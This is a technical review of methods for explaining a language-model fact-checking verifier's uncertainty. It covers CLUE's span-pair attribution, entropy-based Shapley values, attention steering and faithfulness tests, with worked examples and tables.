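If each span had the same effect with or without the other, the entropy with both would be 0.233. The actual entropy is 0.653 higher because the spans push the model towards different labels.

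This is the main reason to score pairs when explaining certainty. Sun argues for pairs because single tokens miss the links between claim and evidence, but that also applies to verdicts. The argument from entropy is stronger. In this example, the spans affect the logits independently. For the "supports" logit, the infection rates get 2, the other span gets 0, and the interaction is exactly zero, so scoring the spans separately would lose nothing. The interaction comes entirely from converting the logits into entropy.

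Single-span deletion does a little better than the Shapley values here. Removing either span from the full input lowers the entropy by 0.220, so deletion identifies both as sources of uncertainty. It doesn't show what each one conflicts with, so in a longer input with several such spans, the reader would have to guess which ones conflict with each other.

A large positive interaction term does not always mean conflict. The next table repeats the calculation for two spans that both favour "supports", and for spans that add 4 instead of 2.

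| The two spans | Entropy with one | Entropy with both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, 2 each | 0.666 | 0.885 | +0.653 |
| Agree, 2 each | 0.666 | 0.177 | −0.055 |
| Conflict, 4 each | 0.177 | 0.739 | +1.483 |
| Agree, 4 each | 0.177 | 0.006 | +0.750 |

Two strong spans that agree have a larger interaction than two moderate spans that conflict. The first strong span removes most of the uncertainty, which leaves little for the second to remove, and the formula counts this redundancy as an interaction. A safer sign of conflict is higher entropy with both spans than with either one alone, which occurs only in the two conflict rows.

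### What CLUE's scores measure

CLUE, by Sun and colleagues, scores pairs of spans, which is the right form for finding conflicts. But it ranks the pairs by their weight in the model's answer, not by their effect on the entropy. A pair could therefore rank first because it determined the verdict, even if it barely changed the entropy.

Attention weights also have no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether a pair of spans raises or lowers the entropy. The direction has to come from the relation label (agree, disagree or unrelated), which a second language model assigns by reading the text, without measuring anything in the verifier.

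Whether a claim–evidence pair is labelled as agreement or disagreement is a weak guide to whether it raises or lowers the model's certainty. When both passages contradict a claim, their disagreement with it makes the model *more* certain that the claim is false. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample answer of roughly this form in its prompt. The claim attributes about 0.1 °C of warming to carbon dioxide, both passages give evidence against that figure, and the verdict is "False". Disagreement should lower certainty mainly when the passages conflict with each other, which the label on a single claim–evidence pair does not show.

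The sample answers in that prompt also introduce the three span pairs as the parts with the "most impact on my certainty". A model that follows these examples will presumably write this about any pairs it receives. The claim in the finished explanation then comes from the prompt's wording, and nobody has measured the impact it describes.

### Attributing uncertainty directly

Several methods explain a model's uncertainty itself. Most were developed for other kinds of data, and their definitions of uncertainty vary.

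The simplest explanation of certainty reuses an attribution for the verdict. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) computes deletion and Shapley scores for the predicted label and takes the words with negative scores as the explanation of uncertainty. In one example, a classifier labels a text positive with 69% confidence, and removing "dreadful" and "hard" raises the confidence to 93%. In film reviews, negations such as "not" were among these "uncertain words" but did not stand out among the words that favoured a label. This is some empirical evidence that explanations of certainty and of the verdict differ in real models.

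If the tie in the two-span example is settled as "supports", this method would flag the 51-country finding, whose Shapley value for the probability of "supports" is −0.27. So the method can find evidence that opposes the verdict. But it would miss a span that only moves probability between the other two labels. Such spans can occur in claim verification, which has three labels, but not in a task with two.

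Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, instead make entropy the payoff in the Shapley formula. In their motivating example, a quantity $Y$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Ordinary Shapley values give all the credit to $X$, because the best guess for $Y$ is $X$, even though $Z$ determines how far off that guess is likely to be. With entropy as the payoff, $Z$ gets credit.

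For a classifier, their estimate of total uncertainty is the same entropy formula CLUE uses, so in principle the method applies directly to a verifier. It still assigns credit to one feature at a time, which is why the two conflicting spans each received −0.107. It also requires deciding what a feature's absence means. One option is to compute how uncertain the label would be if the feature were unknown. Another is to average the model's entropy over the values the feature usually takes. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) uses the second option because the first needs probability distributions that are intractable to compute. Its scores measure whether a feature makes the model more or less uncertain than it is on average.

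The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of these values. The value of −0.107 compares the full input with a state in which all labels are equally likely. Suppose instead that replacing both spans with spans from other inputs gave an average entropy of 0.60. The two values would then add up to 0.285, and by symmetry each would be +0.143, so both spans would seem to *increase* uncertainty. Neither answer is wrong, but a sentence such as "this span lowered the model's certainty" has no definite meaning until the baseline is specified. Even with the second baseline, the two positive values would not show that the spans conflict with each other.

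*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) does score pairs of features. It measures uncertainty as the variance of the predictions of several neural networks trained for the same task. Variance is built from products of predictions, so the method attributes it to pairs. It applies ordinary attribution to each network's prediction, then computes how the scores of two features vary together across the networks. Suppose one network gives two features scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 3 and 2. Each prediction is the sum of its scores, so the predictions are 1 and 5, with a variance of 4. Each feature accounts for 1 by itself, and the pair accounts for the remaining 2. On regression datasets such as house prices and wine quality, the method explained uncertainty more faithfully than ordinary attribution did.

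However, passages can conflict without the networks disagreeing. Watson and colleagues split total entropy into a part due to the data, which is the average entropy of the individual models, and a part due to the model, which is the remainder. Suppose every model in a group gives "supports" and "refutes" a probability of 0.468 each. The total entropy is 0.89, and all of it comes from the data. If instead half the models give "supports" a probability of 0.787 and the other half give "refutes" 0.787, the average probabilities are similar and the total is 0.96, but 0.29 of it comes from disagreement between the models. In the first group the predictions have no variance, so the method of Bley and colleagues would have nothing to explain, even though the passages conflict as sharply as they can.

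Other methods look for changes to the input that would make the model more certain. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) uses a second model, trained to generate realistic inputs, to search for a small change that reduces uncertainty. Its method is unrelated to the fact-checking system with the same acronym. *δ-CLUE* (2021) extends the search to return a varied set of such changes, since there is often more than one. In fact-checking, editing a passage of evidence this way would mean inventing evidence, since a fact-checker can't change what a study found. Edits to the claim seem more useful. If "lowers your risk of catching COVID-19" gave a much more certain verdict than "lowers your risk of COVID-19", the fact-checker would learn that some of the uncertainty came from the claim's wording.

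*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) does something similar with spans. One language model finds ambiguous spans in the input, and another writes possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers that mean the same. Each span's score is its Shapley share of the drop in entropy from the clarifications. The method performed well at detecting ambiguous inputs, and the paper also applies it to medical dialogues. For claim verification, it would cover ambiguity but miss the basic case of conflict, because two passages can contradict each other without containing an ambiguous phrase.

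Weight of evidence, an older idea from information theory, avoids entropy altogether. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes it as a basis for explanations:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} - \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \ln\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The right-hand side is the weight of the evidence $E$ for hypothesis $A$ against hypothesis $B$. It is positive when the evidence favours $A$, and it equals the amount by which the evidence shifts the log odds. In a softmax, the log odds of "supports" against "refutes" are the difference between the two logits, so the infection rates have a weight of +2 and the 51-country finding has −2. Two irrelevant spans would have weights of 0 and 0. The total is zero in both cases, but the separate weights show that one model has strong evidence on both sides and the other has none. For explaining conflict, these signed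 weights seem clearer than a list of entropy values. However, with three labels someone has to choose which two to compare, and if the passages overlap, the weight of the second depends on the first. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses the measure to evaluate other explanations.

None of these methods appears to have been tested on claim verification. The nearest case is *CUE* (2023), a method for finding the tokens that make text classifiers uncertain. Its tasks include natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *CUE* reports that classifiers tended to be overconfident when the two sentences shared words, and could wrongly predict that one followed from the other. A verifier that relied on "vitamin D" appearing in both claim and passage would be making a similar mistake,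 and its low entropy would come from a word match with no conflict nearby.

One could test CLUE's own output directly by recomputing the entropy three times for each of the three selected pairs, once without the first span, once without the second, and once without both. The nine runs would take about 3.3 seconds and would show whether a pair labelled "disagree" really made the model less certain. Finding influential pairs that the attention scores had missed would require the same calculation on a longer list of candidates.

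### Uncertainty without a conflict between spans

Even a perfect search for conflicting spans would leave some of the model's uncertainty unexplained. Sun and colleagues name three sources outside CLUE's scope: insufficient evidence, gaps in the model's knowledge, and contradictions between the passages and what the model learned in training.

If both passages are off topic, the model may be just as uncertain with them as without them. Every span then has zero effect, and the correct explanation is that relevant evidence is missing. A method like CLUE would still present the three top-ranked pairs of phrases as reasons, however small their scores. Alternatively, the model may label irrelevant passages "neutral" with high certainty, in which case the entropy doesn't show that evidence is missing.

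Human annotators can distinguish these cases. The guidelines in *VeriTrail* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported statements in generated text, include a label for conflicting evidence with no clear resolution. Annotators can use a separate column to record that they are unsure of their label, for example because the evidence is relevant but perhaps too weak, or because they may have misread the claim. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a system that also treats the cases differently. When the supplied document is insufficient, the system can search further sources, and if those conflict with the document, it answers "Uncertain". The distinction matters in practice because more searching may fix a lack of evidence but will not necessarily resolve a conflict.

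**Gaps in the model's knowledge.** A passage might report levels of 25-hydroxyvitamin D, the form of vitamin D that blood tests usually measure. A model that did not connect this term with the claim could be uncertain even though a specialist would find the evidence clear and sufficient. The relevant words are in the input, but they don't conflict. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to distinguish such gaps from ambiguity in the question. As a check, the researchers clarified the questions and measured uncertainty again. It fell substantially when the diagnosis was ambiguity, but only modestly when it was a knowledge gap. The diagnosis came from a more advanced model than the one under study, so the method can't be used in the same way on the best available model.

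**Memory that contradicts the passages.** The Canadian field hockey claim from DRUID is an example, since a passage that also mentioned football made Llama much less certain of it. Deleting the passage would reveal this effect, but a method that pairs spans would have no second span to use, because one side of the conflict is in the model's weights. It would have to link "football" to some phrase in the claim, which would place the conflict between two compatible texts. Running the verifier once on the claim alone would show its answer without evidence. A large difference between that answer and the one with evidence would at least indicate that memory was involved.

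## From spans to a written explanation

CLUE's search produces a list of scored phrase pairs, such as "lowers risk" with "not correlated" at 0.30. Sun and colleagues have a second language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. They then give the labelled pairs to the verifier, which writes its verdict and an explanation of its certainty.

### Labelling the pairs

The labeller receives the claim, both passages, the pairs and two worked examples. It is instructed to copy each pair exactly and add "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated", taking the full context into account. It needs the context because the words "D" and "is not" alone don't show how they relate. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, which cost about $0.003 per item.

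They checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on the 150 HealthVer pairs, 35 of which they had already found to have an incomplete or underspecified span. GPT-4o labelled 129 (86%) correctly. In 12 of the 21 errors it marked an agreement as "unrelated", typically because one of the spans was a fragment such as "D". Some of the labelling errors therefore come from span extraction, and a better labeller might not remove them.

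Qwen2.5-14B's explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 wrongly labelled pairs (62%), compared with 44% of all supplied pairs across HealthVer. There is no sign in this small sample that the model leaves out pairs with a wrong label. The 150 pairs came from 50 items, three from each, so between 5 and 13 of the 50 explanations must have mentioned at least one wrongly labelled pair.

### The prompt

The verifier's prompt contains three worked examples, followed by the new claim, its two passages and the three labelled pairs. It instructs the model to give a verdict and explain how each pair's relation affects the model's "overall confidence". The baseline prompt is nearly the same but supplies no pairs, so the model has to choose them itself.

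These models write from left to right and give the verdict first, so the verdict can influence the explanation but the explanation can't influence the verdict. Sun and colleagues chose this arrangement, called self-rationalisation, because earlier studies found it more faithful than having a separate system write the explanation afterwards. Sun's overview of such systems also describes "explain-then-predict" models, which write their reasons first and infer the label from them. That order would be awkward for explaining certainty, because writing the explanation could change the certainty. But when the verdict comes first, a model that has just written "refutes" may tend to give reasons for "refutes", whatever produced the verdict.

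Neither prompt includes the entropy, which the verifier computes in an earlier run. Either prompt would be the same whether the entropy were 0.1 or 1.0, so the model has to explain a degree of certainty without being given it. The model might have some internal access to its own uncertainty, but the procedure doesn't depend on this.

Unlike the first run, the second includes GPT-4o's labels for how the claim and the passages relate. Sun and colleagues argue that using GPT-4o doesn't make the method less transparent, because it only judges pairs that the verifier's own attention has already selected. GPT-4o doesn't influence that selection, but its labels are in the prompt when the verifier writes its final verdict, so they could change the verdict. A "disagree" label between the claim and a passage nearly gives away the answer. If the labels do change the verdict, the entropy from the first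 run describes a verdict reached without them.

### Steering the model's attention

In the second variant of CLUE, the prompt stays the same and Sun and colleagues also alter the model's attention while it writes. They adapted the technique from an existing method called PASTA. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that a head gives to token $j$ when it updates token $i$, and let $s_i$ be the total weight it gives to tokens inside the three selected pairs. In each chosen head, the steered weight is

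$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/Z_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is in a selected span} \\ \beta A_{ij}/Z_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases} \qquad Z_i = s_i + \beta\,(1 - s_i)$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, every token outside the selected spans loses 99% of its weight, and dividing by $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to one again. If a head gives 5% of its attention to the selected spans and 95% to everything else, the spans get $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095)$, or 84%, after steering. A head that gave them 20% would give them 96%. The proportions among the selected tokens don't change.

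This is a drastic change, so Sun and colleagues apply it to only 100 heads, about 5% of the 1,920 in Qwen2.5-14B. PASTA picks heads by their effect on accuracy. For CLUE they picked them by their effect on entropy. They took 300 validation items, switched off one head at a time, recomputed the entropy and averaged the absolute change over the items:

$$\text{importance}(\ell, h) = \frac{1}{300} \sum_{X} \big|\,u(X) - u_{\setminus(\ell,h)}(X)\,\big|$$

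Here $\ell$ is the layer, $h$ is the head, and $u_{\setminus(\ell,h)}$ is the entropy with that head switched off. For Qwen, the search takes 576,000 runs. Running them one after another would take about 58 hours at 0.364 seconds each, though batching would shorten that. The search has to be done once for each model and dataset.

Steering does not encode how two spans relate. It increases attention to "lowers risk" and "not correlated" equally, whether the label is "agree" or "disagree". It also increases attention to fragments, which Sun and colleagues suggest may be why the steered text can be less natural.

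A more serious difficulty is that steering is already active when the model writes its verdict. The 100 steered heads were selected because removing them changes the entropy most, so altering them all could easily change the certainty that the text is supposed to explain. The reported entropy would then differ from the entropy of the steered model that wrote the explanation. Recomputing the entropy with steering on would measure this difference and take a fraction of a second per item.

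Once the heads are known, CLUE adds little running time. On HealthVer with Qwen, both variants took 17.2 seconds per item, about two seconds more than the baseline. Steering accounts for about a hundredth of a second of the difference.

### A close reading of the windmill explanation

*Show me the evidence* prints explanations made with the CLUE method for eight claims from DRUID. Warren and her colleagues gave the model's output a uniform opening sentence and layout, matched its length to that of the verdict explanations, and added the spans and the certainty percentage where the model had left them out.

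One of the claims is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. The verdict is "False", with a certainty of 31%. Evidence 1 is a fact-check of a meme that attributes this view to a professor. It explains that the meme leaves out part of the original text, in which a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as it took to build, but one on a good site could do so within three years. Evidence 2 is a short statement that building wind turbines does not take more energy than they generate over their working lives.

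The 31% is probably the entropy rescaled so that 100% means no uncertainty and 0% means three equally likely labels. It can't be the probability of the verdict, because the most probable of three labels always has a probability of at least 33%. If it is rescaled entropy, 31% corresponds to 0.76 nats, and the model would have given "False" a probability between 0.49 and 0.74. A reader who takes 31% as the chance that the verdict is right would conclude that the claim is probably not false, which is close to the opposite of what the model computed.

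The explanation then gives three points:

| Words from Evidence 1 | Words from the claim | Relation | Stated effect on certainty in "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy invested…" | The claim as a whole | Contradiction | Raises it |
| "will 'never generate' the energy invested" | "…never generate as much energy as was invested" | Agreement | Lowers it |
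| "expended to" | "invested in building" | Agreement | Lowers it |

The headline in the top row denies only that a professor said something, not that what he reportedly said is true, so it contradicts the claim less directly than the explanation suggests. The sentence that does contradict the claim, about paying back the energy in three years, doesn't appear.

The middle row uses words from the same headline but omits the preceding "No, a professor didn't say". Without that phrase, the words match the claim almost exactly, and they appear in the explanation as a reason for doubt. The same headline is therefore used as evidence both against the claim and for it.

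"Expended to" comes from a clause about the energy "expended to build the structures", and it means much the same as "invested in building". But the two phrases share only the undisputed point that building a windmill takes energy, which has no bearing on whether the windmill later generates that much energy. It is hard to see why this should make anyone less certain that the claim is false. The word match may have lowered the *model's* certainty, in which case the explanation would be faithful and would reveal a weakness in the verifier, but there is no way to tell without a measurement.

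A human reader would probably see a different source of uncertainty. The claim is only that a windmill *could* fail to generate as much energy as went into building it, and according to Evidence 1, a badly placed one may. The explanation omits both this point and Evidence 2. The verdict explanation for the same claim includes the three-year figure and Evidence 2, and it summarizes the evidence better, but it doesn't address why the certainty is only 31%.

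It is unclear how CLUE picks its top three pairs, but here all three join the claim to Evidence 1. When Sun and colleagues tried CLUE with three passages, they took the best pair from each of the six combinations of claim and passages. The windmill explanation suggests that CLUE instead ranked all pairs together, or that the model did not keep to the pairs it received. Either way, CLUE is meant to expose conflicts between passages, but this explanation doesn't compare them.

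### Where the direction comes from

In the windmill example, the verdict is "False", so a pair that disagrees with the claim is said to raise certainty and a pair that agrees is said to lower it. This rule is a reasonable guess about the model, but it can be applied using only the verdict and the label, without measuring the entropy.

The rule doesn't cover pairs labelled "unrelated", so the model generates its own account of how they affect certainty. For a claim about support for background checks among gun buyers, *Show me the evidence* prints an explanation that pairs "support" in the claim with "owners" in the evidence. The two are described as "seemingly unrelated", but also as contributing to "the overall coherence of the argument" and so increasing certainty. The explanation also misquotes the claim, giving the share of gun owners as 18% instead of 82% in the same sentence that describes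 the match as perfect.

In another case, the stated effect on certainty is wrong as a reading of the evidence. The claim is that a satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas, and the verdict is "False". One passage reports that the pictures of the hotel came from an AI art platform, which is a strong reason to disbelieve the claim. The explanation pairs this with the words "supposedly opening", says that the two agree, and concludes that they make the system *less* certain that the claim is false. "Supposedly opening" doesn't occur in the claim. It comes from the same passage as the words about the art platform. CLUE's extraction only pairs spans from different parts of the input, so at least one half of the pair must have come from the writing or editing stage.

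The worked examples in the prompt may contribute to such confusion. In one, the claim attributes a saying to Winston Churchill. One passage attributes it to a clergyman, the other to Churchill, and the verdict is "False". In the sample answer, the clergyman "decreases my certainty in the claim" and the match with Churchill is "increasing my certainty". These phrases describe certainty that the claim is *true*. For certainty in the verdict, which the entropy measures, both directions should be reversed. The global warming example in the same prompt uses that other convention, with certainty "toward False", so a model that imitates both examples has no consistent guide to what "certainty" refers to.

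Anyone with access to the verifier could test how much the explanation depends on the labels by changing "agree" to "disagree" for one pair and generating the explanation again. If the stated effect flips while the claim, the passages and the entropy from the first run stay the same, the label determined the stated effect. The wrong labels that reached the explanations make this likely, but they don't show how often it happens.

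### How closely explanations follow the pairs

Sun and colleagues measured how closely the explanation keeps to the supplied pairs in two ways. Coverage is the share of supplied pairs that the explanation mentions (ideally 1), and the extraneous share is the share of pairs in the explanation that were not supplied (ideally 0). They also measured entailment by turning the verdict into a sentence such as "The claim is refuted by the evidence" and counting how often a separate language-inference model judged that it follows from the explanation.

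Where the table shows two numbers together, the first is for the prompt alone and the second is for the prompt with steering. Coverage and the extraneous share don't apply to the baseline because it receives no span pairs.

| Verifier and dataset | Coverage | Extraneous share | Entailment, baseline | Entailment, CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | 0.33, 0.44 | 0.68, 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.75, 0.80 |
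| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | 0.20, 0.28 | 0.38, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.78, 0.77 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | 0.10, 0.23 | 0.83, 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.61, 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | 0.08, 0.15 | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.65, 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.82, 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | 0.23, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.76, 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, HealthVer | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90, 0.89 |

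These scores are low for a task that consists of discussing three given pairs. Without steering, OLMo mentioned about one supplied pair in twelve on DRUID. Even with steering, Qwen's explanations on HealthVer covered about 1.3 of the three pairs on average, and more than half of the pairs they discussed were not among those supplied. DeepSeek's model, which is trained to reason at length before answering, covered two of the three but also added more pairs of its own.

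Qwen's extraneous share on DRUID, 0.20, is much better than the rest because its explanations there contained little. Its coverage of 0.28 means that they included less than one supplied pair on average, so the average explanation can have discussed only about one pair in total.

Steering raised coverage in every case. Sun and colleagues write that it also improved the extraneous share, but that share rose from 0.43 to 0.47 for Gemma on DRUID, and it rose for DeepSeek's model too. Some of the poor scores may come from how mentions are matched to the supplied spans. If the match has to be close, a model that sensibly expands "D" to "vitamin D" would lose coverage and gain an extraneous pair.

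Low coverage weakens the main argument for CLUE, which is that the spans come from inside the model. A reader cannot tell which phrases in an explanation came from the attention weights and which the model added while writing. An interface could easily solve this by marking the supplied spans or printing the three pairs next to the text.

The entailment scores are higher, and every CLUE score in the table is above its baseline. It is less clear what these scores mean for explanations of certainty. Entailment is a sensible requirement for explanations of verdicts, but here it may reward one-sided texts. If an explanation of the vitamin D verdict gave equal weight to the infection rates and the 51-country comparison, "the claim is supported" would not follow from it. The measure would count that as a failure, even though it might be the most honest explanation available for an uncertain verdict.

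Sun and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-14B as the labeller, so that the whole procedure ran on one open model. With Qwen as the verifier and steering on, coverage fell from 0.44 to 0.41 on HealthVer and from 0.28 to 0.25 on DRUID. The extraneous share rose by 0.05 on both, and entailment fell by 0.02. Faithfulness, measured by Entropy-CCT, also fell somewhat. They conclude that an open labeller is feasible. That seems right for the fluency and consistency of the text, but coverage and entailment hardly depend on whether the labels are correct. An explanation still covers a pair even if it repeats the pair with the wrong relation. A hand check of Qwen's labels, like the one for GPT-4o, would be more informative because it would measure their accuracy.

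### Other ways to put certainty into words

CLUE needs the verifier's logits and attention weights, so it can't explain a model that is available only through a company's service. GPT-4o can label pairs for an open verifier, but CLUE can't explain GPT-4o's own certainty. Running an open model on the same claim doesn't help, since its explanation would be about its own entropy. The alternatives differ in what they need and in what they give the reader:

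| Approach | What the reader gets | What it needs | Closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | Pairs of phrases with stated effects on certainty | Logits and attention weights | No |
| CLUE's baseline prompt | The same kind of text, with pairs the model chooses | Text output | Yes |
| Graph-guided explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Training the model | No |
| Verbal hedge | A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" | Text output | Yes |
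| Self-reported confidence | A number | Text output | Yes |
| Sampled answers | The split between verdicts, with reasons for each | Several text outputs | Yes |

**Graph-guided explanations.** G-TEx, a method Yuan, Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also starts from important spans but changes the model itself. As Sun describes it, they first train a model such as T5 to predict labels and extract the tokens or pairs that matter for its predictions. They turn these into a graph and feed it into the model through an added graph neural network layer, which lets connected tokens exchange information. They then train the model again to produce both the label and an explanation, with human-written explanations as the target.

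On three datasets of inference and common-sense questions, the resulting explanations were more faithful than those from ordinary training, and people slightly preferred them. Highlighting pairs helped more when the answer depended on how two texts relate, as it does in claim verification; otherwise, single tokens helped more. Yuan and colleagues did not test the method on fact-checking, and it explains verdicts, not certainty. Adapting it to certainty would require training it on human-written explanations of why a model is uncertain, and no human knows that for any given claim. CLUE avoids this problem because it requires no training.

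**Verbal hedges.** A hedge is easy to read and any model can produce one, but it gives no reason for the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues cite several studies in which models' hedges did not match their actual uncertainty. A program could fix the mismatch by choosing the phrase from a measured score, for example "probably" below some level of entropy and "possibly" above it, but the hedge would only be as accurate as the score. *Justified or Just Convincing?* found no advantage in hedging only the least confident answers with any of three scores: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the model's own rating, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct.

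Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is the simplest method, but the results from 2026 are mostly discouraging. Several frontier models did worse than a calibrated random baseline in a benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The benchmark used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that states 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, and on average it does best by stating its true chance of being right.

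Smaller models may not vary their stated confidence at all. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Entropy computed from the logits in a single run separates right answers from wrong ones much better than this stated confidence does. The verifiers in the CLUE experiments are only a little larger, so these results support the decision to use entropy.

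*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers looked for the directions in a model's internal vectors that represent how likely its answer is to be right and how much confidence it will state. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. So the model contains a fairly well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, but its stated confidence barely reflects that estimate. Pushing the stated confidence towards the internal estimate made it much better calibrated, though this requires access to the model's internals. CLUE's written certainty explanations might be just as detached from the internal signal, because they are also statements by the model about its own certainty.

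The fact-checking system in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* uses a certainty-and-consistency score to choose whether to answer directly, run a targeted search, reflect before searching, or search in depth. Choosing this way improved results on false claims by up to 15.2%. The score's advantage over stated confidence held for both proprietary and open models. For some users, a system that looks for more evidence when it is uncertain may be more useful than one that explains why it is uncertain.

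**Disagreement among sampled answers.** A language model usually picks its next word with some randomness, so the same question can produce different verdicts. If ten runs on the vitamin D claim gave seven verdicts of "supports" and three of "refutes", the split would be a rough measure of certainty. The reasons given in each run could also be combined into an explanation: "Seven answers relied on the infection rates and three on the 51-country comparison." The 2025 study on what multiple responses reveal about a model's uncertainty takes a similar approach, using a stronger model to diagnose why the responses differ. Such an explanation would show both sides of a conflict and would work on any model. However, the reasons are again the model's own account, and the infection rates may not be what produced the seven verdicts.

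Recent evidence on the split itself comes from another task. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested two inexpensive models and a flagship, GPT-6.1-Sol, on extracting the names of hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from security reports. The two inexpensive models stated an average confidence above 80%, but only 5% to 32% of their extractions counted as correct. For vulnerabilities, their stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.84 to 0.94, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for the share of five samples that repeated an extraction. Extracting a vulnerability that a report mentions only as background counted as a mistake. Because of this strict scoring, the absolute figures are a poor guide to claim verification, but the advantage of sampling over self-report is more likely to carry over.

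Agreement between samples still does not prove that they are correct, because all of them are based on the same text and a misleading passage can skew them all. A single sentence with a false attribution, which Qian inserted into a report, overturned between 95.6% and 100% of the high-confidence judgments tested.

Five samples are also too few to measure moderate uncertainty. With probabilities of 0.73, 0.15 and 0.12 for the three labels, all five verdicts would agree 21% of the time, making the model look completely certain. At the sampling temperature of 0.7 that Qian used, which makes the most likely label even more likely, they would agree 44% of the time.

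With more samples, though, users of a closed model could delete the 51-country finding, sample the verdict again and see whether the split changes, which CLUE does not do. If the share of "supports" rose from 0.73 to 0.85, about 100 samples of each version would be enough to distinguish the change from chance. Each sample could be just the verdict, which takes far less time to generate than an explanation. A sentence such as "without this finding, the model answers 'supports' more often" would then be based on a measurement, even though nobody outside the company can see the model's logits.

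## Perturbation tests of faithfulness

To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change the verifier's input and measure how its output changes. If the explanation is a set of highlighted spans, they can delete those spans and run the model again. A written explanation can't be deleted from the input, so they insert a word into the claim or a passage, generate a new explanation, and check whether it contains the word.

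### Deleting the spans and keeping only the spans

Two deletion tests have become standard for highlights. As Sun describes them, comprehensiveness measures whether the model's confidence in its verdict falls when the highlighted words are missing, and sufficiency measures whether those words alone preserve the verdict. In symbols,

$$\text{comp} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{suff} = f(x) - f(r)$$

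Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the original verdict for the whole input, $r$ is the highlighted part and $x \setminus r$ is everything else. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier gives "supports" a probability of 0.73 for the vitamin D claim, 0.41 without the two infection rates, and 0.70 with only those rates. Comprehensiveness is then 0.32 and sufficiency is 0.03. If another passage repeated the same rates, deleting the first pair would not change the probability, so the highlight would fail the comprehensiveness test but still pass the sufficiency test.

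Both tests can target certainty if entropy replaces $f$, which can change the result. In the earlier example of two conflicting spans, the infection rates and the 51-country finding together give an entropy of 0.885. The infection rates alone give "supports" a probability of 0.79, so they are sufficient for that verdict. But the entropy drops to 0.666 because the conflicting 51-country finding is missing.

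The main objection to these tests is that the altered text is unlike anything in the model's training data. Three pairs of two-token spans contain at most 12 tokens. For a claim with two passages of HealthVer's average length, a sufficiency test would remove at least 83 of the 95 words and leave fragments such as "lowers risk not correlated". If the verdict changes, the cause could be the missing information or the garbled input. Comprehensiveness suffers less because most of the text remains, but it has a different weakness with "neutral" verdicts. A verifier that answers "neutral" when it has little evidence will probably still do so with even less, so every highlight would score close to zero.

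Sun adds that a deletion can remove useful context and that each test covers only one kind of dependence between highlight and verdict. One remedy is to weaken the words' vectors inside the model instead of deleting them. Another is to compare removing the highlight with removing the same number of random words. This controls for the amount of damage but not its kind, since removing a whole phrase harms a sentence differently from removing scattered words.

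### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs compared

Sun and colleagues used both tests in their 2024 comparison of attribution methods, which appeared at NAACL in 2025. They compared single tokens, token pairs and Louvain span pairs, scoring each with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, or with the two-token versions of these methods. They used BERT and BART fine-tuned on SNLI and FEVER, which gave 12 combinations of scoring method, model and dataset in which to rank the three types.

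Three span pairs usually contain more words than three single tokens, so deleting the top three of each would favour the spans. Sun and colleagues therefore counted the distinct tokens in the top three span pairs for each input and let the other methods remove the same number. The random baseline removed as many tokens as the span pairs contained on average. Each removed token was replaced with a mask token. This suits BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, better than it would suit the text-generating verifiers in CLUE, which have no mask token.

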